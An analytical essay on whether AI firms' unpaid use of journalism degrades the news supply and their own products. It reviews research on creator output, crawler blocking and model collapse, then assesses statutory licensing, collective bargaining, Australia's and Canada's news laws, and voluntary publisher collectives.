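Radsch and Montoya think AI companies will eventually damage their own products if the law lets them use most journalism without paying. In the loop they call content cannibalization, publishers that have lost income produce less original work or close their sites, AI companies have worse material to train on and retrieve, and their systems give worse answers. The Open Markets Institute calls the result "sloppification".

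There is good evidence that publishers have closed their sites, mixed evidence that creators produce less, and little evidence so far that AI systems have got worse. The loop may also partly correct itself. If AI answers about the town got worse and its newspaper was still publishing, some people would go back to reading it.

### Do unpaid creators produce less?

In *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament that Radsch cites, Peukert (2025) separates the stock of existing works from the flow of new ones. Paying for last year's school board story adds nothing to the stock, because the story already exists. The payment matters only if the newspaper expects more payments like it and therefore sends a reporter to the next meeting.

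In Peukert's model, the harm from a shortfall in new articles can depend heavily on how much freshness matters. Suppose a collection of 1,000 articles loses a tenth of its informational value each year, so publishers have to add 100 articles a year to maintain it. If they add only 80, the maintenance ratio is 0.8. Peukert raises that ratio to a power that represents the importance of freshness. The AI product loses 20 percent of its value if the power is 1, but only about 2 percent if it is 0.1. The right power is presumably high for questions about last night's news and close to zero for questions about grammar, but Peukert lists the importance of fresh data among the factors that are still poorly measured.

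In her Brookings article, Radsch reads the study as showing that creators tend to reduce their output when they discover that AI companies have trained on their work without paying. Peukert does say this, citing four studies of image platforms, three of which found that output fell by about 20 percent. But in three of the four, the platform had introduced AI tools or begun to accept AI-generated pictures. Artists there may have cut back because they faced new competition, whether or not anyone had trained on their work. Peukert says that none of the studies can identify the reason.

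The remaining study is the closest to Radsch's claim. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) examined Unsplash, a site where photographers give their pictures away under a permissive licence. In August 2020, Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 nature photographs that anyone could use to train commercial AI. The query that selected them took eligible pictures in no deliberate order, so whose work got in was partly a matter of luck. Photographers whose work was in the dataset left the site more often than the others. Those who stayed uploaded about 40 percent less per month, or roughly 20 percent less according to a later version of the study. Professionals and successful photographers reacted most strongly.

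However, these photographers did not post less on Instagram, so they seem to have kept taking pictures but stopped giving them to Unsplash. That supports Radsch's point that creators close access, but not her point that they create less. Most were also giving their work away before AI came along and had no income from the site to lose, so their situation differs from that of a newspaper that can no longer pay its reporter.

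Zhao and Berman (2025), the Rutgers and Wharton researchers who measured the visits publishers lost after blocking AI crawlers, examined news production in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*. They found no drop in editorial hiring at large newspapers between November 2022 and May 2024, and the share of job postings for editorial and content roles rose. The newspapers did not publish text faster, but they added images and interactive features, which are harder for a chatbot to reproduce.

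This is evidence against an early collapse in supply, but it covers the publishers and months where a collapse was least likely. Even the smallest of the 30 newspaper sites had about 450,000 visits a day, and the period ended just as Google launched AI Overviews. A newspaper can also keep advertising the same number of jobs while leaving other positions empty.

Paying creators might not protect them, even if it kept AI supplied with training data. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform that shares part of its AI revenue among creators who contribute training data, which improves the AI that competes with them. A creator who has lost her customers may keep supplying data if the AI income covers her costs, whereas an unpaid creator who quits stops supplying it. A newspaper that survived on AI income would keep AI answers accurate while hardly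 anyone read the newspaper itself.

### What people stopped asking on Stack Overflow

Researchers have studied the programming forum Stack Overflow more closely than any news site. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared the forum with four platforms that ChatGPT was less able to replace, including mathematics forums and forums for Russian and Chinese speakers. Posting on Stack Overflow fell 15.6 percent relative to the others after ChatGPT appeared. Users' votes on posts changed little, which suggests the forum lost good and bad posts alike.

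A longer study, *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026), found a pattern that is less worrying for AI companies. It followed questions from 2020 to 2025 and sorted them by difficulty and by how much material the forum already had on the topic. Almost all of the decline in easy questions was in topics with plenty of existing material, while difficult questions rose in both kinds of topic. Topics with little material made up a larger share of all questions, though a topic can gain share on a shrinking forum and still receive fewer questions.

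People apparently stopped asking questions that a chatbot could already answer, and those questions would have added little to the next model's training. If news followed the same pattern, AI would displace yet another article explaining how mortgages work, but not original reporting on a school board.

But nobody pays for questions on Stack Overflow, while a newspaper may use income from popular, easily replaced pages to fund reporting that few people read. If a chatbot draws readers away from the weather page and the recipes, the newspaper may have to stop covering the school board, even though the chatbot can't replace that coverage. This is the most plausible way for the loop to affect local news, and neither the forum studies nor the image studies test it.

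### How much of the web has closed

On the Capitol Forum call, Radsch cited the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit the sources of AI training data. Their paper *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind popular training datasets, including C4, a filtered copy of part of the web. In a single year, site owners fully restricted at least 5 percent of the text in C4 and at least 28 percent of the text from its most actively maintained and important sources. Terms of service, which a crawler cannot read as easily as robots.txt, restricted crawling for 45 percent of C4.

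Later counts cover different sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) uses ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check to compare about 3,200 reputable news sites with about 500 that spread misinformation. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examines the million most visited websites. The newest figures are in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* by the IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry.

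| Source | Sites | What their robots.txt files block | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | Reputable news, September 2023 | At least one AI crawler | 23% |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | Reputable news, May 2025 | At least one AI crawler | Nearly 60% |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | Misinformation, 2025 | At least one AI crawler | 9.1% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | All news outlets, 2025 | OpenAI's training crawler | 34.2% |
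| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Highly factual news outlets, 2025 | OpenAI's training crawler | 55% |
| IPTC | About 500 publishers, 2026 | OpenAI's training crawler | 38.1% |

Blocking of AI crawlers rose steeply between 2023 and 2025, and the more reliable outlets are the ones that block them. Part of the difference may come from size, because reputable sites tend to be more popular and popular sites have more staff to manage crawlers. Whatever the reason, a developer that obeys robots.txt can crawl misinformation sites but is blocked from many good newspapers.

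About half of the publishers in the IPTC count block no AI crawlers, so the supply of open content is far from running out. According to Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells web scraping, 12.7 percent of leading sites block AI crawlers by name, and another 27.2 percent tell all bots to stay out without mentioning AI.

A robots.txt rule is still only a request, and Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite a TollBit finding that 30 percent of scrapes break such rules, more than twice the share TollBit reported for early 2025. Crawlers that obey the rules have collected less. *Infini-News* (2026), which processes 1.3 billion news articles gathered by the non-profit Common Crawl, shows the monthly number of articles dropping from about mid-2023, as news publishers began to bar Common Crawl's bot. Common Crawl gives its data away, so academics and small developers probably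 lose more than OpenAI or Google, which can pay for contracts.

### A model in which the best publishers leave first

*When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) models the whole loop mathematically. Its central quantity is the extraction rate, the share of a page's value that an AI search engine keeps without sending a visitor back. Suppose the best possible publisher earns $10 from an open site when the engine keeps nothing. It could instead close the site and earn $6 from subscriptions and licences, less a fixed cost of $2. If the engine keeps 80 percent, staying open earns $2 and closing earns $4, so this publisher closes.

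A publisher with 40 percent of that quality would stay open, earning 80 cents. Closing would earn it only 40 cents, because the fixed cost would take up most of its smaller income. As extraction rises, the open web therefore loses its best publishers first. Those that remain have less money for new work, and they shift to short-lived material such as live data, which an engine cannot use for long. Above a certain rate of extraction, new work no longer replaces what goes out of date, and the open web shrinks towards nothing.

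The order in which publishers leave in the model matches the counts of blocked crawlers fairly well. The extinction result deserves less weight because the model assumes that only income from search visits pays for new open content. Under that assumption, a newspaper with 5,000 loyal subscribers and no search traffic would produce nothing, which is plainly wrong. Peyronnet also assumes that closing a site means giving up search traffic, but a real newspaper can block OpenAI and stay in Google. He does not estimate where the threshold lies, so the model cannot show whether the web is near it.

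### What a model loses without news

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained models with and without the sites whose robots.txt files barred AI crawlers in January 2025. Removing all of those sites cut the training text by 8 percent. They then also removed the articles of 1,158 news publishers to simulate all of them opting out. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

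| Training text | Average score on ten general tests |
|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5 |
| Without sites that had opted out | 42.8 |
| Also without the 1,158 news publishers | 42.6 |

The differences are too small to mean anything. The models without the closed sites did worse at facts from tables and lists and at rejecting statements written to mislead them. In a separate experiment, adding closed medical sites back improved medical knowledge. But removing news publishers did not hurt scores on questions about politics or about how facts had changed over time.

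This is the best direct evidence against the claim that models need newspapers for training, with two reservations. The models were tiny by current standards, and on one of the ten tests they scored about 20 percent, the same as guessing among five answers, so that test could not reveal much damage. Fan and colleagues also found that other sites had republished many of the closed articles. Passages matching New York Times articles appeared in 0.354 percent of documents before the researchers removed the closed sites and in 0.267 percent afterwards. The models could therefore still learn from newspapers that had opted out, which would not have been possible if the articles had never been written.

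### Model collapse

In her paper on Cloudflare, Radsch also compares training AI models on text written by other models to making photocopies of photocopies. She warns that the models grow less faithful to reality and may eventually collapse.

In a small example of how this could happen, 99 of 100 articles are about national politics and one is about the school board. A very simple model learns these proportions and uses them to pick topics at random for 100 new articles. The chance that it never picks the school board is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If each later model trains only on the previous model's articles, a topic that has disappeared cannot come back. The school board is gone after two rounds in about 53 percent of cases, and after ten rounds in more than 80 percent. Rare topics tend to disappear while common ones survive, even though no single model makes a serious mistake.

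Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with language models in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval churches with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When they kept a tenth of the original text in each round, the models deteriorated much less.

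Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) examined that last point in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. Developers normally keep their old data, so the researchers added each round of AI text to all the earlier data, and performance no longer collapsed. They also proved, in a simple statistical model, that errors keep growing if new text replaces the old but stay below a fixed limit if the text accumulates. In the school board example, the original article would remain in the training data, though it might make up a smaller share of it.

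Later research suggests that the effect depends on the kind of AI text a developer uses. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Dohmatob and colleagues showed mathematically that even a small fraction of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models and found that models learned faster from a mixture of ordinary and AI-rephrased web text. Textbook-style passages written from scratch by an AI did more harm, in a pattern that resembled collapse.

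*Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) cites research by Shumailov and colleagues for the claim that AI-generated data cannot replace human-made content. That claim is too broad, since text rephrased by AI can replace some of it. The photocopy comparison is also too broad, because a developer can keep the original and choose which copies to use. The main difficulty for AI companies is telling human text from AI text as the web fills with AI text. Using only text from before ChatGPT would avoid this problem but leave out recent events.

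### Why progress in mathematics says little about local news

AI models in general became much more capable through late 2026, while newspapers closed their sites and AI text spread across the web. If either change was already holding the models back, better training methods and more computing power outweighed it. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026), which harshly criticizes AI companies' use of other people's work, acknowledges the argument that AI also gives something back, including many new results at the frontier of mathematics.

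But developers can improve a model at mathematics without any new human text. The model attempts a problem thousands of times, a proof-checking program finds the attempts that work, and the developer trains the next version on those. A similar method works for code, because a computer can run each program and test it. Each round of checking adds new, reliable information, unlike the photocopying in Radsch's comparison.

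No program can check whether a school board voted five to two. A model could write a thousand plausible versions of the vote, and nothing in its training data would identify the right one. Someone has to attend the meeting, watch a recording or read the minutes. Better reasoning helps a model detect that two reports conflict, or extract the result from 60 pages of minutes. Progress in general ability therefore helps AI systems use existing reporting, but it doesn't produce new reporting.

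### Retrieval and the facts nobody reports

Radsch told The Capitol Forum that more and more of the sources AI systems need for retrieval are off limits. This argument is stronger than the one about training, because an answer about last night's events may depend on a single page.

However, fewer publishers block crawlers used for retrieval than block those used for training. In the IPTC count, 38.1 percent of publishers block OpenAI's training crawler, but only 20 percent block the one that builds its search index, and 24.8 percent block the one that fetches pages when a user asks a question. Only 1.2 percent block Microsoft's Bing. Blocking may not keep a publisher's content out of AI answers. PPC Land mentions an analysis in which AI systems still cited sites that blocked crawlers.

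There are few good tests of how closed sources affect accuracy, and the closest evidence concerns misinformation. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found false information in 28 percent of answers from 11 leading models. NewsGuard built its questions around known false claims, so the figure does not apply to ordinary questions about the news. The models have also improved since then.

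Alyukov and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the link in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They asked four chatbots about claims spread by a network of pro-Russian websites. Only about 5 percent of the answers repeated the disinformation, mainly on subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered, which researchers call data voids. The result fits Radsch's argument, but reliable coverage was scarce because the subjects were obscure, not because publishers had blocked crawlers.

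A better experiment would ask an AI system a few hundred questions about events of the past week, then remove the best source for each from the search index and ask again. The second answer would probably be about as good if another outlet had covered the event. But if only a small-town newspaper had reported a local vote, for example, the system would have no reporting to draw on. It might reply that it has no information, give last year's result, repeat a rumour from Facebook, or confuse the town with another of the same name.

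AI could fill some of these gaps. Many school boards publish minutes or stream their meetings, and an AI system can transcribe a three-hour video for very little money. The transcript would include the vote, but not what a board member admitted in the car park afterwards, or that the contractor is the chairman's brother-in-law, unless someone had asked. Some public bodies also publish less when they know that nobody is watching.

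The most likely result for local news is therefore a fluent answer with a fact missing, so "sloppification", which suggests visibly worse answers, is a slightly misleading name. Users may not notice the omission because they have never heard of the fact. Standard tests will not detect it either, because test questions need known right answers, and a vote that nobody reported cannot supply one. AI systems could keep getting better scores while they had less and less information about small towns.

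### Why no AI company wants to pay first

AI companies might let local reporting disappear even if Radsch is right that they need it. Suppose companies A and B are each deciding whether to pay local newspapers $3 million a year. Each $3 million funds reporting worth $2 million to A and $2 million to B, because both can crawl it. Each company is therefore $1 million worse off if it pays, whatever the other does, even though both would be $1 million better off if both paid than if neither did.

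| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | A gains $1 million, B gains $1 million | A loses $1 million, B gains $2 million |
| A does not pay | A gains $2 million, B loses $1 million | Neither gains anything |

A does better by not paying, whether or not B pays. If B pays, A gains $2 million instead of $1 million, and if B doesn't, A avoids a loss. B reasons the same way, so neither pays, and both end up worse off than if they had both paid.

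This problem gets worse with more AI companies. In Peyronnet's model, a company that takes less from publishers bears the whole loss from doing so, but with ten equal companies it receives only a tenth of the benefit. Even companies that plan for the long run take more as their number grows, until the open web is barely worth using. If there are enough companies and they consider only today's answers, each takes as much as it can.

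Newspapers can change these incentives if they can block companies that do not pay. In the example, if B pays and A does not, A now gets nothing, so A would rather pay and gain $1 million. But if B does not pay, A still loses money by paying alone. The companies could therefore end up both paying or both not paying, and each will pay only if it believes the other will. Even this requires blocking that works, including against resellers and websites that rewrite the story.

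A very large AI company might pay for reporting even if no other company did. If each $3 million of reporting were worth $4 million to A alone, A would fund it whatever B did. This complicates an anti-monopoly argument, because the company with the most users has the strongest reason to sustain journalism. But a large buyer can also hold down the price. *Market Design for AI* (2026) argues that a dominant AI company will pay creators too little to sustain high-quality work, because it gains more from the savings than it loses from the lower quality. Google, the obvious example of such a company, has had less reason than anyone to pay, since its search crawler already collected the pages for free.

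The free-rider argument also depends on AI companies gaining equally from the same reporting. If richer data helps one company gain an advantage over the others, as ProMarket argues, that company may pay for reporting because its rivals will not have it. This helps explain why deals exist, but it favours publishers whose content is worth having exclusively. A fact from the school board story is no longer exclusive once one chatbot has repeated it in public.

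### How much leverage publishers have

Radsch, who titled a 2024 article *AI Needs Us More Than We Need It*, still argues that publishers have more bargaining power than they use. The claim is reasonable for publishers as a group. If they all withheld new reporting, AI answers about current events would get worse within hours, and AI companies would have to respond.

A single publisher has much less power, for the reason Sag gives about single works in a training set. Blocking also reduces visits to the publisher's site now, if Zhao and Berman are right, while the harm to the AI company is small and comes later. And a newspaper can hardly threaten to go out of business, since it would suffer first and most.

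Slow deterioration is a poor bargaining tool for the same reason. An executive deciding what to pay this year has little reason to worry about answers in 2035, particularly if rival systems will have the same gaps. A publisher can bargain with information that people are asking about today and that the AI company cannot get elsewhere. The small-town newspaper's reporting meets only the second condition, so an AI company would probably notice the loss only if hundreds of local newspapers closed their sites together.

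## Proposed remedies: statutory licences, collective bargaining and disclosure

Hundreds of local newspapers are unlikely to close their sites at the same time without help, so Radsch and Montoya want legislators to change the terms between publishers and AI companies. The Open Markets Institute's press release lists five proposals. Statutory licences and collective bargaining could bring publishers new money. Disclosure and attribution would help establish how much each publisher should get, and inclusion rules would give small outlets a share. The press release leaves many details open, so several entries in the table describe the usual form of such laws.

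| Proposal | Who pays | Who sets the price | How the money is divided | American law needed | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | AI companies | Congress or a royalty board | A collecting body applies published rules | Act of Congress | Most publishers have no deal |
| Collective licensing and bargaining | AI companies | The two sides, perhaps with an arbitrator | The publishers' own body decides | Antitrust exemption, federal or state | Publishers are weak alone |
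| Disclosure | AI companies bear the cost of reporting | Nobody | No money to divide | Federal or state | Publishers don't know prices or uses |
| Attribution with payment | AI companies | The licence or contract | By measured contribution | Probably federal | Payment bears little relation to use |
| Inclusion of small outlets | Larger publishers, through smaller shares | The licence or contract | Minimum payments or extra weight | Part of a licensing or bargaining law | Small outlets miss out |

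### A statutory licence that publishers can leave

Under a statutory licence, an AI company could use the school board story without the newspaper's permission, as long as it paid a fee. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that Congress would have to create such a licence, because copyright is federal law and overrides state law. The newspaper would register with a collecting body and receive its share of the fees without negotiating with OpenAI or Google. That would remove the legal costs that keep small publishers out of direct deals.

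In her Brookings article, Radsch prefers a statutory licence that individual publishers could leave to negotiate their own deals. The statutory rate would then be a minimum for publishers with bargaining power. News Corp would leave if OpenAI offered it more, but a small-town newspaper would stay because nobody is offering it a better deal.

The publishers that stay could suffer when others leave. Suppose AI companies pay $100 million a year for everyone's work, and publishers that supply half its value then leave. If the fee stays at $100 million, AI companies pay twice for the work of the publishers that left. If a royalty board halves the fee, the remaining publishers get the same as before, but they have lost the members whose work AI companies would miss most. In music, the major publishers rely heavily on collective licensing for revenue, yet have spent years trying to end it for certain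 streaming rights, according to Priest (2021) in *The Future of Music Copyright Collectives in the Digital Streaming Age*.

Whether a statutory training licence works would also depend on fair use. If the courts hold that training is fair use, AI companies would have no reason to buy the licence unless Congress narrows fair use or imposes the fee regardless of copyright. The licence would therefore save publishers from waiting for the courts only if Congress itself decided whether AI companies must pay for training.

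### How music sets and divides its fees

Radsch cites music as proof that collective licensing works at scale. Songwriters in the United States get much of their income through two systems.

Radio stations, bars and streaming services need permission to perform songs in public. They buy blanket licences from performing rights organisations such as ASCAP and BMI, each covering every song in the organisation's catalogue. ASCAP and BMI each control millions of songs, so antitrust settlements dating from 1941 limit what they can do. If either can't agree a fee with a customer, a federal court sets it.

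Streaming services also need permission to copy songs, and Congress created a statutory licence for this. The Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three judges, sets the rate. The main rate for 2026 is 15.3 percent of a service's revenue, and that 15.3 percent includes what the service pays ASCAP, BMI and similar bodies. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which began work under a 2018 law, identifies each song's owners and pays them according to the song's share of streams. On $1,000 of revenue, songwriters and their publishers receive about $153, and a song with 1 percent of the streams earns about $1.53.

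The collective is fairly cheap to run. The Trichordist's *Stubhub & Co. Launch Stealth state-by-state legislative offensive strategy*, a post on a musicians' advocacy blog, quotes a statement that the collective has distributed more than $2 billion and that streaming services have paid more than $160 million to run it. That is about eight cents for each dollar distributed, including the cost of setting it up. AI content marketplaces that charge publishers reportedly keep between 15 and 50 cents.

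Regulated prices can be badly wrong, however. In 1909, Congress set a fee of two cents for each copy of a song and left it there until 1978, although consumer prices rose more than sixfold. Record companies, which own the recordings and negotiate with Spotify privately, get roughly half of its revenue, more than three times the songwriters' share. Part of that gap reflects what record companies spend on production and marketing, but songwriters have long blamed regulation for the rest. A royalty board for AI would have even less information, because nobody knows what most articles are worth to an AI company, and the terms of private deals, the obvious benchmark, are mostly secret.

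Economists have also criticised the lack of competition in music licensing. Ebin and Reitman say streaming inherited a framework from older ways of delivering music, with uniform prices and "almost no role for price competition". They think this framework was arguably reasonable when direct negotiations were costly and usage was hard to monitor. According to NYU Stern's *Digitization Offers Prospect for Music Licensing Reform*, the economists Lenard and White argue that price regulation entrenched collective licensing and the organisations that run it. The *PRO Consent Decrees Paper* (2020), a survey of possible reforms, includes a proposal to replace blanket licences with an online marketplace like eBay. The AI content marketplaces roughly follow this model, and so far they have had too few buyers.

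News also differs from music in ways that weaken the comparison. Someone who wants to hear "Yesterday" won't accept another song, so Spotify needs the rights to it. An AI system can take a national election result from any of dozens of reports. Spotify can easily count how often people play a song, but current methods can't reliably measure how much an article contributed to an AI system's answer.

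### Keeping smaller AI companies in the market

Licence fees could make the AI industry more concentrated. ProMarket's *AI Content Licensing* summarises an argument by the law professors Mark Lemley and Jacob Noti-Victor that large AI companies may agree to pay for content they could use for free, because paying raises their rivals' costs. Lemley and Noti-Victor call this "anticompetitive acquiescence". Peukert and the law professor Kristelia García share the concern about concentration, and both propose regulated access to content.

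Peukert wants a single blanket licence for training on copyrighted web material, open to every qualified developer on the same terms. A public authority or collecting body would run it, a board would review the fee regularly, and larger AI companies would pay a greater share. If the fee were a flat $10 million, it would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and all the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million. If it were 2 percent of revenue, the large company would pay $200 million and the startup $200,000. But a company that gives its model away, or builds AI into a search engine, has no obvious AI revenue on which to base a percentage fee.

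García would intervene only where a publisher sells exclusively to one AI company. The buyer could keep exclusive access for perhaps six months, and then any developer could license the same content at a statutory rate. Congress would deliberately set that rate to be somewhat less attractive than the price publishers and developers would agree on in an efficient market. Publishers could avoid the statutory rate by not signing exclusive deals. Economists call this kind of rule a penalty default, because it encourages people to negotiate something better.

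García's licence would probably apply less often than she expects. She describes OpenAI's contract with News Corp and Amazon's with the New York Times as exclusive, but News Corp has since licensed content to Meta, and the Times had already licensed content to Google. Her proposal would also do little for small-town newspapers, which have no exclusive deals to trigger the licence. Peukert's plan would help both small publishers and small AI companies, but only if the board set a sensible price.

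Radsch wants to avoid entrenching the largest AI companies, so she suggests size thresholds like those in the European Union, where the strictest platform rules apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users. Thresholds would spare startups, but a newspaper would get nothing when an exempt startup used its story. Large AI companies might also buy the story from an exempt reseller, which would make Radsch's proposed ban on resellers that ignore publishers' terms more important.

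### Exempting publishers from antitrust law

Collective licensing leaves the price to negotiation. Publishers authorise one body to sell licences on their behalf. In the extended form, which is common in the Nordic countries, the body's licence also covers publishers that never joined, unless they opt out. Sectoral bargaining would also set terms for a whole industry.

American publishers that agree on a price among themselves risk breaking antitrust law. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which Congress has considered in several versions, would let them negotiate jointly with the largest platforms. Radsch thinks states could also help. California and Oregon have considered laws to make platforms pay for news. California's legislators dropped their bill in 2024 after Google agreed to contribute to a journalism fund.

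*A Roadmap to Sectoral Bargaining Through Parker Immunity*, a paper by Hanley and Callaci for the Open Markets Institute, sets out a legal route for states to enable sectoral bargaining. It relies on a 1943 case in which the Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law did not forbid California from organising its raisin growers to limit supply and support the price. Later rulings added that the state must have a clear policy and actively supervise the scheme, so a legislature couldn't simply give publishers permission and leave the rest to them. The paper is about labour markets, so applying its argument to publishers would be a new step.

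An antitrust exemption lets publishers agree not to sell separately, but it doesn't require AI companies to buy. That is why the Australian and Canadian laws combined bargaining rights with pressure on the platforms. A state probably couldn't order AI companies to pay for copying, because copyright is a matter of federal law.

### Has bargaining worked in Australia and Canada?

The Open Markets Institute's press release says collective bargaining has "already proven effective in Canada and Australia". Radsch's Brookings article is more cautious, saying the two countries have shown bargaining codes to be "legislatively viable".

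Australia adopted its News Media Bargaining Code in 2021. The government could designate a platform, which would then have to negotiate with registered news businesses. If they could not agree on payment, an arbitrator would choose between their final offers. The government never designated a platform, but the threat was enough for Google and Meta to sign more than 30 agreements in the first year. These agreements were widely reported to be worth A$200 million to A$250 million a year, according to *News Bargaining Incentive* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian Department of Infrastructure. The terms are secret, so outsiders can't check the total or how much of it went to small publishers.

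The code applied only to platforms that carried news, so a platform could escape it by removing news. Meta stopped renewing its Australian deals in 2024. The Australian Treasury's *News Bargaining Incentive fact sheet* (2024) says the code prompted deals, but also says Meta's decision challenged the code.

After Canada's Parliament passed the Online News Act, Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram there in August 2023, so it owed publishers nothing. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year to a single collective, which divides it mainly by the number of journalists each outlet employs. Government rules limit private broadcasters to 30 percent of the money and the public broadcaster to 7 percent. The parliamentary budget office had estimated that the law would bring in about C$329 million a year from all platforms.

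The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that Canadian outlets lost 85 percent of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram in the year after the block. Nearly a third of the local outlets that had been active on social media stopped posting. An outlet that relied on Facebook for readers could easily have lost more from the block than it received from Google.

The Australian and Canadian laws brought in substantial money, and Canada has a published formula for small publishers' share. But Australia relied mostly on separate, secret deals, so it is weak evidence for collective bargaining. The money in both countries also came from companies that distribute news, mainly Google. Whether AI companies would pay or drop news, as Meta did, depends on how much they would lose without it. A chatbot that couldn't discuss current events in Canada would be noticeably worse,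 so AI companies would find it harder to do without news than Meta did. They might still manage without the smallest outlets.

### Australia's levy

Australia closed the loophole on 20 August 2026, when its parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive. The Jakarta Post's *Australia passes law to levy tech giants that fail to pay* (2026) reports that it will cost technology companies millions of dollars if they do not strike deals with local media. Stan's *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (2026) reports that the law covers large search and social media platforms with more than A$250 million in Australian advertising revenue, whether or not they carry news. They owe 2.5 percent of that revenue, but can reduce or avoid the levy by making deals with at least eight news businesses.

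A platform with A$4 billion in advertising revenue would owe a levy of A$100 million. Each dollar it pays a large publisher cancels A$1.50 of the levy, and each dollar it pays a small or medium-sized one cancels A$2. It could cancel the whole levy by paying about A$67 million to large publishers or A$50 million to smaller ones. This gives the platform a strong reason to make deals, as the government intends. But publishers as a group would get more if the platform made no deals, because the government would distribute the whole A$100 million to them.

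A single deal can cancel at most a quarter of the levy. In LSJ's *New laws to make tech companies pay for news will help*, Caroline Fisher and Sora Park of the University of Canberra criticise this limit because four large deals could cancel almost all of the levy and the other four could be tiny. The government had briefly lowered the limit to 17 percent, which would have required at least six substantial deals. It reversed the change after Nine and News Corp objected, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026). The association of regional newspapers welcomed the final law for its higher number of deals.

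Fisher and Park also complain that the levy applies only to advertising revenue, whereas the original plan was to charge all of a platform's Australian revenue. The Australian Government replied in *Press conference, Canberra* that raising the rate from 2.25 to 2.5 percent would keep the total for publishers the same.

The law, which is the newest version of Radsch's best-known precedent, does not cover companies simply because they develop AI. It requires Google to pay or make deals because of its search and advertising business, but it does not require OpenAI to do so. It therefore leaves out many of the companies Radsch wants to charge.

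### Voluntary collectives

Publishers have also begun to sell AI licences together without waiting for legislation. The largest attempt, now called the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), started in September 2025 as the RSL Collective, alongside the Really Simple Licensing standard. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) describes it as a non-profit led by publishers. *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー* (久遠, 2026) reports more than 3,000 participating media brands and publishers, about twice the number its co-founder Doug Leeds had earlier given the Reuters Institute.

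In November 2026, Yahoo became the first company to buy the ILC's licence, for its AI search engine Scout. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reports that Yahoo pays one fee for access to the whole collection. The fee is a percentage of revenue that rises as revenue grows, so a new AI company would pay little at first. This is close to what Peukert wants, but without a regulator. Deck (2026), who quotes Guaglione's article in a piece for Nieman Lab, reports that a publisher's payout depends on how much of its content the AI product uses and whether the product credits the source. A publisher whose work Scout uses only to check a fact might therefore get less.

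Leeds would not disclose Yahoo's fee, so publishers outside the collective still have no price to compare with their own. By a rough calculation, the ILC would have to collect $30 million a year to pay 3,000 members an average of $10,000 each. If it took 15 percent of revenue, its customers would need to earn $200 million a year from the licensed products.

Guaglione also describes an estimate by the analytics firm Mather Economics that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. Within three years, that might exceed spending on American display advertising. Mather based the estimate on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and on how models improve with more training data. But those companies earn much of their money from programming and office work, to which newspapers contribute little. The estimate also doesn't cover whether AI companies would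 agree to pay.

Denmark is a better test of whether publishers gain by acting together. Its collective, DPCMO, represents almost the entire Danish news industry, so an AI company can't easily find another professional source of Danish news. The Reuters Institute reports that DPCMO has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines for the snippets in their results, though DPCMO and Google still disagree about the final price. ProRata has agreed to build a Danish chatbot from licensed content. But OpenAI has refused to pay, and no Danish publisher has a contract with it. DPCMO's chief executive, Karen Rønde, says many technology companies also refuse voluntary mediation or arbitration. In February 2026, DPCMO announced lawsuits against OpenAI and LinkedIn.

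The publishers' unity has not yet got OpenAI to pay, though a court could still order it to. A small country may be too small a market to give publishers much leverage. By staying united, the publishers have also gone without individual deals like those that large publishers in several other European countries have signed with OpenAI.

In Britain, the standards coalition SPUR, whose founders include the BBC, the Financial Times and the Guardian, is developing a licensing framework, but it does not sell licences, and its members can make their own deals. The Copyright Licensing Agency, which already licenses books, journals and magazines to businesses and schools, announced in 2025 that it was preparing a collective licence for AI training. Peukert lists similar experiments by collecting bodies in the United States, Australia and Germany, some of which cover AI use by ordinary businesses rather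 than by model developers.

### What AI companies would have to disclose

Radsch wants AI companies to disclose the sources they use for training and for answers, and to identify who operates each crawler or agent and what it is doing. The list in the press release also includes the terms and pricing of deals. Radsch would prefer a federal law. Disclosure is the easiest of the five proposals to combine with private licensing because no regulator would have to set a price.

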